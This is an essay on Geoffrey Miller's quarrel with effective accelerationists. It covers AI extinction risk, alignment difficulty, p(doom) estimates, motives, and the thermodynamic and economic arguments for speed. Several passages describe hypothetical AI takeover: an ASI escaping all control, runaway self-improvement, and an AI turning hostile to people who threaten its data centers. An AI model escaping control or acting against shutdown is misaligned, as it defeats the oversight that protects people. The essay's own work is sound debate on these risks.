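# Geoffrey Miller's dispute with effective accelerationists on X

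## Who Miller and the effective accelerationists are

Geoffrey Miller is an American evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. He campaigns, often on X (formerly Twitter) as @primalpoly, to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to be developed as fast as possible. Miller regards its followers as reckless, while they see people with his views as the chief obstacle to progress. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. They also disagree about character, since Miller calls building such systems evil.

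A few terms recur on both sides. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do any mental task about as well as a capable human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than all humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what humans want. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that advanced AI wipes out humanity. There is no agreed way to calculate it, so it mostly reflects how worried someone is. Miller put his own at 50% in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. Accelerationists call people with high estimates "doomers", and people who want to slow things down "decels".

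### Miller

Miller grew up in suburban Cincinnati, studied at Columbia and went to Stanford in 1987 for a doctorate in cognitive psychology. He told the physicist Steve Hsu, on Hsu's podcast Manifold, that he came to evolutionary psychology by accident. His adviser had hired two postdoctoral researchers, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who were building the new field by combining evolutionary biology with cognitive psychology, and Miller "just happened to hang out with them". The choice hurt his career. He spent about nine years in temporary posts, many in Britain, and he blames hiring committees that assumed anyone who cited Darwin was on the far right. He now has tenure and counts himself among the "ornery" older academics who "have already been canceled" and say what they like on social media, which partly explains how he posts.

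He also worked on AI in the 1990s. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk where he writes as geoffreymiller, he lists work from that decade on neural networks, autonomous agents, genetic algorithms (programs that breed better solutions by copying, mutating and selecting) and evolutionary robotics, which applies the same method to robots. Shapira credits him with "foundational papers" from those years. He has more technical background than most psychologists who discuss AI, but it predates large language models by a generation, and he then spent some thirty years studying human mating. He was still catching up in August 2022, when he wrote in a post that six hours with Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* had taught him more about AI and machine learning than 60-odd hours of podcast interviews with AI experts.

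Miller is best known for his research on mating. The podcast Clearer Thinking credits him with more than 110 academic publications and the books *The Mating Mind* (2001), *Mating Intelligence* (2008), *Spent* (2009) and *Mate* (2015). Much of this work is about sexual selection, which is evolution driven by competition for mates, and signaling, which is how people and animals advertise qualities that others can't see directly. His work on signaling is probably more relevant to his AI campaign than his work on neural networks, since his main proposal is to strip AI developers of status.

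Miller is also an insider in effective altruism, the community that worries most about AI. Its members try to work out, from evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and many of them rank human extinction through AI among the world's worst problems. Miller has taught college courses on effective altruism and has posted for years on its main forum. In early 2023 he was asking readers there which movies had best widened their moral concern, but by that summer most of his posts were about AI. His forum profile lists longevity and crypto among his interests, which an accelerationist might also list.

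### Effective accelerationism

The earliest known statement of e/acc is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous Twitter users: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The name is a play on effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the movement as clearer about what it opposes, chiefly AI safety research and effective altruism, than about what it favors. Its founders trace its doctrine to the physics of entropy, but many people who adopted the label seem to have used it to express general support for technology and opposition to regulation.

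Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google. *Forbes* named him in December 2023, after a forensics laboratory matched Jezos's voice to Verdon's, and defended doing so as in the public interest. Verdon had by then co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs a new kind of chip for AI and that announced $14.1 million in seed funding the same month. The movement's best-known advocate therefore has a financial interest in AI's growth, as do others in Silicon Valley. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale presented Verdon as having started e/acc to counter "the degrowth and doomer movements".

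The label spread in 2023 when well-known investors put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, including the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Adding the label was easy and didn't commit anyone to Verdon's physics, so the profiles are better evidence of what had become respectable to say than of what these people believed.

It is harder to say who speaks for e/acc in 2026. Verdon is still the obvious candidate. He was still posting in November 2026, when he accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States. Andreessen and Tan endorsed e/acc in 2023, but a profile tag from then doesn't make either of them a spokesman now.

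Miller also criticizes people who don't use the e/acc label. In September 2025 he called Andreessen and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, "pro-accelerationist guys" who had Trump's ear and showed "total contempt for AI safety". Andreessen took the e/acc label, while Sacks belongs to the wider group that argues for fast AI development with few limits. Miller attacks the heads of AI companies too, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both built their companies while talking about the dangers. He has described a faith in superintelligence as the "common denominator" of tech workers, venture capitalists, e/accs and many Rationalists (the community around LessWrong). When Rationalists objected, he replied that he meant these groups overlap, not that they agree on everything.

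Refuting Verdon's views on entropy would not refute Sacks, because a government adviser can favor fast AI development for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the universe. Miller and the accelerationists are also partly competing for the same political coalition. Miller took his case to the National Conservatism conference in 2025, hoping to turn Trump's supporters against Trump's technology advisers.

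### The July 2023 question

On 17 July 2023 Miller asked the Effective Altruism Forum, "What are some good critiques of 'e/acc'?" He wanted medium-length pieces that were intellectually and morally serious. He described the e/accs as a "smallish group" with a strong influence on the Twitter debate about extinction risk. He said they dismissed the risk and the people who worried about it, and rejected any regulation of the AI industry. They wanted to reach AGI, and then ASI, as fast as possible, he wrote, and looked forward to a "post-human" future made up mostly of machine intelligence.

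Miller's question was a fair summary of what e/accs wanted, but it left out that many of them had a view about safety. They thought a market full of competing AI systems would keep AI in line better than a government could.

The first person to answer advised against engaging with e/accs. He thought that effective altruists already spent too much time on them, that their arguments were unusually bad, and that their movement had no political or social power. He did think other AI accelerationists were worth engaging. Another person had been leaning the same way but changed his mind because the chief executive of the software company Notion and the president of Y Combinator now identified as e/acc. He wrote that ignoring e/accs might slow the movement's growth but would also let them persuade people whom a good counter-argument could have reached.

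Another participant had listened to Beff Jezos in live audio discussions on Twitter and came away thinking that the philosophy amounted to worship of entropy. He reported that when people objected that a tendency of the universe is not thereby good, the e/accs changed the subject and said that fighting the universe was pointless because you would lose. Miller agreed with him and concluded that a movement that relied on "vibes, image, and rhetoric" had to be confronted in those terms. That differed from the serious critiques he had asked for, but he received a few of those too. He was pleased with a short set of arguments by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

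A skeptic in the thread asked what e/accs had ever achieved. The answer was few concrete achievements beyond some influence on Twitter, though their arguments resembled those of Andreessen and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had far more reach.

Later events weakened the claim that e/acc had no power. By December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, was warning a defense audience against the movement's attitude to AI, and after the 2024 election Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name. It is much less clear whether rebuttals would have slowed any of this. Nobody in the thread could name a founder who had given up e/acc because of an argument. The first commenter's exception looks better in hindsight than his main advice, since by 2025 the accelerationist Miller most wanted to dislodge was Sacks, who had influence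 because he advised a president.

### Main dates

- May 2022: Verdon and three other pseudonymous authors publish the first e/acc newsletter.
- 31 May 2023: Miller argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that a moral backlash will probably slow AGI.
- June 2023: Andreessen attacks "doomers" in a 7,000-word essay, the subject of Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023).
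- 17 July 2023: Miller asks the forum for critiques of e/acc.
- October 2023: Andreessen follows up with a vision of 50 billion people, covered in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023).
- 1 December 2023: *Forbes* identifies Beff Jezos as Verdon.
- November 2024: Trump wins the US presidency, and several technology executives welcome the prospect of deregulation.
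- 24 July 2025: Miller calls AGI development "frankly evil" on Shapira's podcast, an episode dated by Metacast's *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development* (2025).
- September 2025: Miller calls for the stigmatization of AI developers at the National Conservatism conference.
- 17 March 2026: Miller disputes on the forum that ASI will "magically cure all diseases".
- November 2026: Verdon is still posting, now about the Democratic Party.

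### What survives of the record on X

Most of the quarrel presumably took place on X, and those posts are now the hardest part of it to read. In September 2025 Miller said he had written 80,000 posts and had 150,000 followers. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, complained that month about the tone of the posts and admitted that he knew of no efficient way to search them. He thought he remembered calls for violence, but in five minutes of looking he found nothing that obviously crossed that line, though he easily found insults. A second user looked and found mostly posts in which Miller spoke against violence. Another critic of Habryka did a quick search and found a single obscenity of Miller's own, directed at the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence runs away from human control. These short searches, made by people in the middle of an argument, can't establish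 what the other tens of thousands of posts contain.

Miller said in his defense that he writes differently in different places. "X is for influence, persuasion, and impact," he told the LessWrong users, and he kept other styles for podcasts, forums and academic work. If so, his forum posts and talks are a better guide to his considered views than even a complete set of his posts on X would be.

Few of the X posts are still readable. Miller's August 2022 post about *The Alignment Problem* survives as a repost on another site, and LessWrong users quoted a handful of others during the 2025 argument. The accelerationists' profile labels and Verdon's post about the Democrats are known mainly through other people's accounts of them. Nearly everything else of substance comes from outside X. Miller's material consists of forum posts and comments, a conference talk and a few long podcast conversations,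 while the accelerationists' consists of the newsletter, essays and podcast interviews.

None of this material includes a direct exchange on X between Miller and Verdon, Andreessen, Tan or LeCun. Some may well have happened, since all of them have used the platform and replies are easy to lose. Verdon has debated critics at length elsewhere, including Connor Leahy, who works on AI safety. But the posts and statements now available are largely the two camps describing each other to their own audiences, and a statement by Andreessen about "doomers" is not a reply to Miller unless there is evidence that he had Miller in mind.

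The clearest confrontation on record took place in person, between Miller and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir and part of the wider accelerationist camp. Sankar had just given a speech comparing technology founders to the Founding Fathers when Miller took the microphone during a panel at the 2025 conference and told him that the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism".

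## Miller's case against the accelerationists

Miller had given his own talk from the same stage hours before he confronted Sankar, and he opened it with the argument behind most of his quarrel with accelerationists. He argued that nobody understands how the most capable AI systems work inside or knows how to make a much smarter system want what people want, and that the heads of the companies building these systems admit the result could kill everyone. In his view, building ASI under those conditions is a gamble with eight billion lives, and he wants it stopped.

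### The gamble

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the faulty line when it fails. A neural network is a huge set of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the network does well at its task. Miller told the conference that the best systems had over a trillion weights, and that a person would need about 130,000 years to read them aloud (roughly one every four seconds, without sleep). He exaggerated when he added that "we have no idea how these LLMs really work", since researchers can trace some of what happens inside. The more important limitation is that they can't yet tell from the weights whether a system will behave well in untested situations.

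Researchers distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal for an AI, from inner alignment, which means getting the AI to pursue it. Miller told Shapira that he had a hunch, which he couldn't prove, that both problems were "unsolvable in principle, ever". Most of his reasons concern the choice of goal. He argued that people have no shared morality for an ASI to adopt, and that some would choose terrible goals, such as religious extremists and antinatalists who want fewer sentient beings because they see life as suffering. Well-meaning developers might also fail, because they would try to instill Bay Area liberal values that they had never made consistent, and the ASI might fix the inconsistencies and arrive at a goal that ends humanity.

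Miller's main argument about inner alignment is an analogy with evolution. Genes "align" brains by building animals whose desires tend to spread those genes, and this took tens or hundreds of millions of years. Animals still pursue many things that don't help their genes. I think the analogy shows at most that alignment is hard, because evolution works blindly, while engineers can study their failures. Miller acknowledged that a solution might take ten years or 10,000, and said he would trust distant descendants who thought they had one.

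But Miller's case depends only on alignment taking longer than building ASI, not on alignment being impossible. Shapira thinks both problems are solvable in principle but agrees that a couple of decades is probably too short.

Miller doubts that AI could do the alignment research itself. He thinks human institutions contain centuries of learning about how to manage conflicts of interest, and that an ASI couldn't discover why they work just by watching. He argues that it would have to run experiments on whole societies, which would require totalitarian power. This seems like one of his weaker points, since economists and historians often learn about causes from events they didn't arrange. A simpler and better objection is that people would have to trust alignment work from a system whose own alignment was still in doubt.

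Miller thinks the most likely disaster starts with companies and governments that believe they are in an arms race and build ASI before anyone can control it. He takes seriously "foom", a sudden runaway in which an AI rapidly improves itself, but his case doesn't depend on it. He also worries about a slower route. If machines did all the work, people would depend on an ASI or the state for food and housing, and eventually whichever was in charge might question why it needed them. Shapira worries less than Miller about fanatics using an ASI, because he expects the first ASI to escape everyone's control before a fanatic can use it.

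Miller also said that "every single CEO" of a major AI company had warned of serious extinction risk. That is too strong, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has publicly dismissed doomsday talk, but it is fair for the four men Miller named: Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. More recent testimony comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training large models there and at OpenAI. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that Coxon's farewell note described AI's builders as sincerely convinced that their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The note is good evidence of what builders believe, but weaker evidence that they are right.

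Miller also thinks there is little to gain from the gamble. "What is the hurry?" he asked Shapira. He thinks humanity is doing "incredibly well" and that its other existential risks are manageable. Writing as geoffreymiller on LessWrong, he said nobody needs a "hail Mary" from ASI, because tens of thousands of people in many governments work full time to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In July 2025, he also denied that AI had done more good than harm so far. Shapira disagreed and cited OpenAI's $14 billion in annual revenue, which Miller attributed to people paying for "an exciting new toy". Miller didn't subscribe to any language model at the time. Many accelerationists expect AI to cure diseases and extend lives, so they could accept Miller's odds and still find the bet less absurd than he does.

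### How likely Miller thinks doom is

Miller gave Shapira a p(doom) of 50%, but thought sensible behavior could push it as low as 5% this century and that "if we were really stupid" it could reach 80%. In early September 2025 he told the conference that his figure was "well over 50%", without explaining the increase. He compared building ASI to Russian roulette and said people in AI are only arguing about whether the revolver holds one round or five, which would mean a risk of about 17% or 83%.

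On the Effective Altruism Forum, Miller agreed that p(doom) strikes normal people as "weird, off-putting, pretentious, and depressing". He also complained that it gets treated like a constant of physics, when it depends on how people respond to the danger. His own estimate of p(doom) is therefore partly a forecast about politics. He already accepts that doom isn't inevitable, so pointing this out doesn't answer his argument.

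Miller made a bolder claim at the conference, that "the more you know about AI, the higher your p(doom)". When he posted the talk on the forum, a reader who otherwise liked it objected that he saw no evidence for this. The reader pointed out that Google, Meta and many start-ups employ thousands of people who know frontier models well and keep building them, and he suspected that these people outnumber the doomers. He thought safety campaigners publicize the experts who become alarmed, so the public hears more about them.

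Miller narrowed his claim to say that p(doom) rises with knowledge of AI *risks and AI safety*. He added that AI developers have strong incentives not to learn about those subjects, since they could lose their peace of mind or their careers. The reader replied that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks, so the causation could run the other way. The reader also noted that safety organizations have their own budgets and beliefs to protect.

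I think the reader was right. People who have never considered AI risk will probably become more worried when they first do, because they start near zero. It doesn't follow that an engineer who already knows the arguments would become more worried by studying them further. Miller's point about incentives suggests why engineers might be mistaken, but he would still need data to show that they are.

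### Do accelerationists want humanity replaced?

Miller also accuses some accelerationists of welcoming the end of humanity. On the forum he described an overlap between transhumanism, the movement to take people beyond their biological limits, and an "e/acc cult that dismisses AI risk entirely, and/or that embraces human extinction". He told Sankar that the AI industry regards the human species as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

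Miller accepts some technology that changes people or competes with them. He likes narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as Google Maps and self-driving cars. He has a stake in one such product as chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up with an AI matchmaking app. He also accepts genetic screening of embryos and "modest, gradual" genetic selection that makes people a little healthier or smarter each generation. But he rejects replacing humanity with ASIs to colonize the galaxy faster.

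Miller's hopes for the far future include superintelligence. He told Shapira that the best realistic outcome might resemble Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vast artificial minds run a civilization and trillions of happy humans live in it as something like pets. So he can tolerate machines being in charge, provided people survive and flourish.

The evidence against Verdon is fairly strong. In the e/acc manifesto, which identifies "Beff" as a post-humanist, he and his co-writers disclaimed any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. They wrote that consciousness must move into non-biological forms to reach the stars, and that working to speed up this move was one of the best things anyone could do. They called staying attached to the human form "counter-productive".

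But the manifesto doesn't call for killing anyone. It favors spreading conscious life and predicts that conscious machines will outcompete unconscious ones. A sympathetic reader on LessWrong argued that Verdon didn't expect AI to murder humanity, because he trusted markets to constrain AI and because a world with less consciousness would be worse by his own standards. On this reading, Verdon would be glad if AI survived an asteroid that killed every human, but that doesn't mean he would want the asteroid to hit.

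According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Verdon gives an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". That would answer Miller if the two men meant the same thing by catastrophe, but they may not. Someone who is happy for machines to replace humanity might not count a peaceful replacement as a catastrophe, however few humans were left. Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who has warned about extinction the longest, thought that he and Verdon mostly agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it was good. I think this view understates Verdon's faith in markets, but it explains why Verdon's low estimate doesn't reassure people like Miller.

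Most people who use the e/acc label probably don't hold the replacement view. One hostile critic, writing just after *Forbes* identified Verdon, cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of them accepted it. Andreessen's 50 billion people are hard to reconcile with it, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* says he is among those who think rapid AI development is the only way to save humanity. An anonymous e/acc poster quoted in The New Atlantis told readers to build a family or a start-up and to "do it for everyone who comes next". Verdon has admitted that his first announcement of the movement was a bit of a "shitpost", which is a reason not to treat every line of it as doctrine.

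The view also exists outside e/acc. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when a *New York Times* columnist asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, though he then said it should survive. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes a similar accusation against utilitarians inside AI companies, who want to maximize total well-being and might risk human extinction for a universe of blissful AIs. This is awkward for Miller, because effective altruism has many utilitarians. If only the amount of happiness matters, it is hard to say why the happiness has to be human. The sympathetic LessWrong reader thought that the e/accs had simply said this openly.

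Miller avoids the problem by admitting to a bias. He told Shapira that he wants his "literal, biological descendants" to flourish, and everyone else's too. He also argues, for people who don't share the bias, that if humans released an ASI that spread through the galaxy without regard for anyone living there, "we are the baddies". He has long worried about aliens, and published a paper in 2017 on the risks of sending them messages. The argument works only if there are aliens to harm, but it challenges accelerationists who claim to take the cosmic view.

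The closest Miller and Verdon came to an exchange on X about replacing humanity was in spring 2024, when Verdon linked to a *Wired* article attacking effective altruism and wrote, "It's over. We won." Miller wrote on the forum that Verdon was "presumably" referring to safety advocates who stood in the way of ASI "replacing all of humanity". Verdon's post doesn't mention ASI or replacement, so Miller was reading both into it based on what he already believed about Verdon.

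### What Miller thinks drives them

Miller attributes the AI companies' behavior mainly to money. In a LessWrong comment, he wrote that a hit man will kill for about $50,000, and claimed that Altman and Amodei had betrayed AI safety for alleged fortunes of $2.1 billion and $3.7 billion. He didn't think they had planned to do so. He thought almost anyone tempted by that much money will rationalize, deceive themselves and find admirers to reassure them. He blamed effective altruists for trusting OpenAI and then making the same mistake with Anthropic.

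Both men give other reasons. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, and the company's stated mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Anthropic says powerful AI is coming anyway, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. Amodei also hopes for AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can prove theorems and direct experiments, as quoted in Riley's (2024) hostile commentary, *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*.

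None of this refutes Miller, because people who have deceived themselves would sincerely give noble reasons. But this also weakens his theory, since he can count almost anything Altman or Amodei says as self-deception, and so their words can't test it. Their conduct could test it, for instance if one of them gave up a large profit for safety.

For employees, he emphasizes friendship and status. He wrote that too much AI safety work amounts to taking large salaries for public relations while not upsetting "my Bay Area roommates & friends & lovers" who make the systems more capable. This is plausible, since few people like to tell their friends that their work is immoral. But Miller faces the same pressure. He told Shapira that he cares more about the respect of his friends in effective altruism than about that of his academic colleagues, and many of those friends think AI may kill everyone.

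In 2023 Miller told the writer Art Keller, in *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, that many accelerationists are childless and might come to see AI systems as their "only possible descendant". He urged the industry, "please have some kids!" His own life fits this explanation to some extent, as he had his first child in 1996, around the time he began to doubt that AI was an ethical career. However, he offered no figures, and there are prominent counterexamples. Musk has more than a dozen children and runs an AI company, and Altman continued to develop AI after becoming a father in 2025.

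At the conference, Miller put the most emphasis on the charge that AI developers had made a religion of AI. He said that they were mostly Bay Area atheists with "a god-shaped hole in their souls", which they had filled with a "millenarian cult", one that awaits the end of the present world. In his account, their deity is the "sand god", because sand is used to make silicon chips, and the chips are used to build a superintelligence that is supposed to know everything and do anything. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly writes of tech "prophets" who present a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

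Miller tailored this charge to a largely Christian audience. When a forum member asked whether he shared that audience's fear of atheism, he replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. Critics of the safety movement accuse his side of the same thing. Duncan, for example, describes the Rationalists as a community that "incubated salvation stories". Comparing a belief to religion may explain why people hold it so fiercely, but it doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

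In the July 2023 thread, Miller also offered a diagnosis specific to e/acc. He wrote that the movement used "flagrantly macho rhetoric" and portrayed people who worry about AI as weak and effeminate, while being eager for a "fetishistic submission to AI". He conceded that psychoanalyzing opponents might seem "unseemly". The jibe suits people who boast of strength and look forward to handing everything over to machines. Two years later, though, he told Sankar that the AI industry consisted largely of "feminized transhumanists", which is the kind of insult he had complained about.

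### How far the motives matter

Miller's account of motives is relevant to deciding whom to trust. Verdon sells AI hardware, so his near-zero estimate deserves less weight than the same estimate from someone with nothing to gain. Altman's and Amodei's warnings might deserve more weight, since people don't usually tell customers that their product could kill them. Some critics suspect the warnings are meant to advertise the product's power, but Coxon denied this in his resignation note, when he presumably had less reason to promote it.

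However, dismissing accelerationists' estimates of the risk as biased doesn't show that the risk is high. If every accelerationist were greedy, had no children and worshipped silicon, their assurances would be worthless, but the probability that an ASI kills everyone would not change. That probability depends on how such systems work and what people do about them. Accelerationists who impugn doomers' motives face the same problem, as when Andreessen called AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" in a post on X that Clarke reproduces in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*.

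Miller's theory also does little to explain the psychologist Steven Pinker, the optimist he knows best. Pinker has been his mentor for decades and wrote him letters of recommendation. Miller told Shapira that Pinker was "woefully misguided about AI risk for reasons I don't really understand", and guessed that he hadn't read much of the literature. Miller didn't accuse him of greed or of worshipping a sand god. In a later piece, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real and argues that doomerism may be counterproductive. Miller would have to answer that argument on its merits.

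## The accelerationist case for speed and Miller's replies

Verdon bases his case for speed on physics, and Andreessen bases his on economics. Both conclude that governments should leave AI developers mostly alone and that delay harms people. Someone can reject Verdon's physics and still find Andreessen persuasive, as many people who like the e/acc label probably do.

### Verdon's argument from physics

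Two months after the first e/acc newsletter, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the theory behind e/acc. It started from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that energy flowing through matter can push the matter into arrangements that absorb more energy and give it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this.

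Verdon and bayeslord focus on free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. In the simplest textbook case it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Living things must keep capturing free energy to stay alive, and things that copy themselves capture more of it, so Verdon and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of the same principle. They see intelligence as a faster kind of adaptation, since an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. They also call capitalism a form of intelligence because companies and states compete for resources too.

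They get from there to policy through a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Competition between firms likewise depends on differences in quality, which let money move to the better ones. They argue that regulation makes firms more alike, and they think regulators' models of society are too crude to make up for the loss. In a Twitter audio discussion transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), one of the founders said the alternative to helping the "techno-capital machine" was to "give the keys to a few hall monitors".

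Fisher's theorem describes selection among things that keep reproducing, so it can't be used to decide how much variety to accept when one bad variant could end the whole population. Steve Hsu raised this with Verdon on Manifold in 2026, suggesting that safety advocates would welcome variety as long as the worst outcomes for humans became very unlikely. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because disruptive inventions come from the unlikely extremes. But people often do make it, as with commercial flying, which became much safer and much cheaper over the same decades. Verdon also compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and let their gains compound, but a careful investor avoids any bet that could lose all the money.

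### From what the universe does to what people should do

Readers of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* objected that a tendency of the universe isn't good just because it exists, a point that also came up on Miller's forum. One imagined a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. Another suggested knocking down all tall buildings, since gravity pulls things down.

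A defender of e/acc answered that nobody was proposing to simply let things happen. In his view, life is what is worth expanding, and a virus that wiped out humans would be bad because humans have the best chance of taking life to other planets. This answers the objection about the virus, but it no longer derives morality from physics. The defender has chosen to value the spread of life, much as Miller has chosen to value his descendants, and thermodynamics doesn't favor either choice.

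Verdon himself answers that energy capture is a more objective measure than happiness. He told Hsu that pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist, so it would be better to measure persistence directly. For a civilization he uses the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the logarithm of the power they use. He compared people who call this inhuman to people yelling at Galileo. But Galileo was describing how the planets move, whereas Verdon is recommending a goal, and measuring a rise in a civilization's power use doesn't establish that anyone should want it.

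Verdon also appeals to inevitability. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's manifesto as saying that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Verdon told Hsu that people can't stop progress but can avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way. Shortly before, he had said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, so it is unclear why it should matter in his theory. Thermodynamics also explains little about speed. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the rate of a reaction is a matter of kinetics, and that a reaction that runs too fast can blow up in the chemist's face.

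### Andreessen's argument from growth

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because birth rates are falling and resources are limited, he concludes that growth has to come from technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else. He also borrows Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't know what millions of buyers and sellers know. AI matters so much to him because he sees it as a "universal problem solver", and he hopes that abundant intelligence and energy will eventually make all physical goods as cheap as pencils.

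This argument is stronger than Verdon's, since technology has plainly made people richer and longer-lived. Miller accepts much of it, but he disagrees that ASI belongs on the list with vaccines and electric light. Andreessen writes that people will always be "the masters of technology", and Miller doubts this will hold for ASI. Nordhaus's percentages don't resolve the disagreement, because they come from inventions that didn't wipe out the people who used them.

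They also disagree about jobs. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, because doing one thing takes time away from another. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Miller told the 2025 conference that growth would create new jobs, but that other ASIs would take them, since they could learn any job faster than a person could. Miller's argument is stronger, because comparative advantage shows that unequal parties can both gain from trade, not that the weaker party's wage will cover food and rent.

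Andreessen and Miller both object to the usual remedy, a universal basic income. Andreessen wrote that it would reduce people to "zoo animals", and Miller warned that every child would become a ward of the state.

### Fear and control

Verdon's main charge against doomers in 2026 was that they help bring about what they fear. He calls this "hyperstition", a self-fulfilling belief, and says that "the car goes where the eyes look". In his examples, researchers obsessed with dangerous viruses might make one and let it leak, and a company obsessed with cyberattacks might train a model to carry them out. He also thinks that today's AI systems have little interest in their own survival, but that if this changes, people who want to bomb data centers will give them a reason to be hostile.

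The history of the AI companies gives this some support. John Greer, who was filming the interview for a documentary, reminded Verdon that Altman had given Yudkowsky some credit for the progress of AI, and that people in Berkeley regretted having helped it along. Verdon agreed that doomers had painted a vivid picture of AGI, which company leaders then saw as a hugely valuable product. But fear can also prevent disasters, as when programmers who worried about the year 2000 bug spent years fixing it. And if people built AGI companies out of fear, one reasonable lesson is that they should have refused to build AGI, as Miller says.

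Verdon also objects that a ban would concentrate power. Hsu laid out the argument for him, which is that a ban works only if it covers every country, since even Singapore could overtake the rest by continuing to develop AI. A worldwide ban would need something like a world government, and whoever ran it would decide which AIs exist. Verdon added that this government would have to watch "every ounce of compute" and suppress whole branches of knowledge. He expects it to attract people who want power for themselves, and he said he would rather die than live under it.

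Verdon's example was Anthropic. He thinks Amodei is a good person but too trusting. He said the company had already lost control of its Mythos model, because the government had used it for warfare against Anthropic's wishes and Anthropic's other customers no longer had access to it. He would rather spread AI widely, through open-source models and a Second Amendment-style right to own computing power.

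This is a serious objection, and Miller doesn't have a complete answer to it. He wants strict treaties and "the will to enforce them aggressively". How intrusive enforcement would be depends on the hardware. As long as training the strongest systems takes enormous data centers, inspectors can concentrate on those and ignore basements. Verdon's company is trying to change this with chips that he hopes will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If he succeeds, a ban would require much more surveillance than it would now. But spreading AI widely also gives more people access to dangerous systems. Verdon answers that better AI will defend against worse AI, which assumes that defense keeps up.

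He told Greer that he used to favor complete decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary, perhaps including some regulation of AI. For the moment, though, he thinks "no regulation is best until we figure out" how the technology works. Miller also thinks people don't yet understand the technology, but he concludes that nobody should build ASI until they understand it.

### What a year of delay costs

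Andreessen's most quoted claim is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that a prevented AI could have averted is "a form of murder". A writer at Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. Miller accepts narrow AI, so his ban would still allow a program that designs drugs. Andreessen's argument therefore applies to Miller's position only for lives that ASI would save and narrower systems wouldn't.

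Some people who want to slow AI down take the claim seriously. When campaigners called for a moratorium in 2023, a Twitter user asked them to think of terminally ill people who might not live until Christmas. A safety advocate discussing this objection wrote that faster AI might be the best hope for grandparents in their nineties, but that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe still seemed too high. A forum member who had thought about the question while his wife was dying came to the same view.

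The tradeoff can be put in numbers, purely as an illustration. About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. Suppose that ASI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only the 8 billion people now alive count. A year's delay then costs 55 million lives. It also saves 8 billion lives multiplied by the amount it takes off the probability of extinction. The delay breaks even when:

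reduction in extinction risk = 55 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

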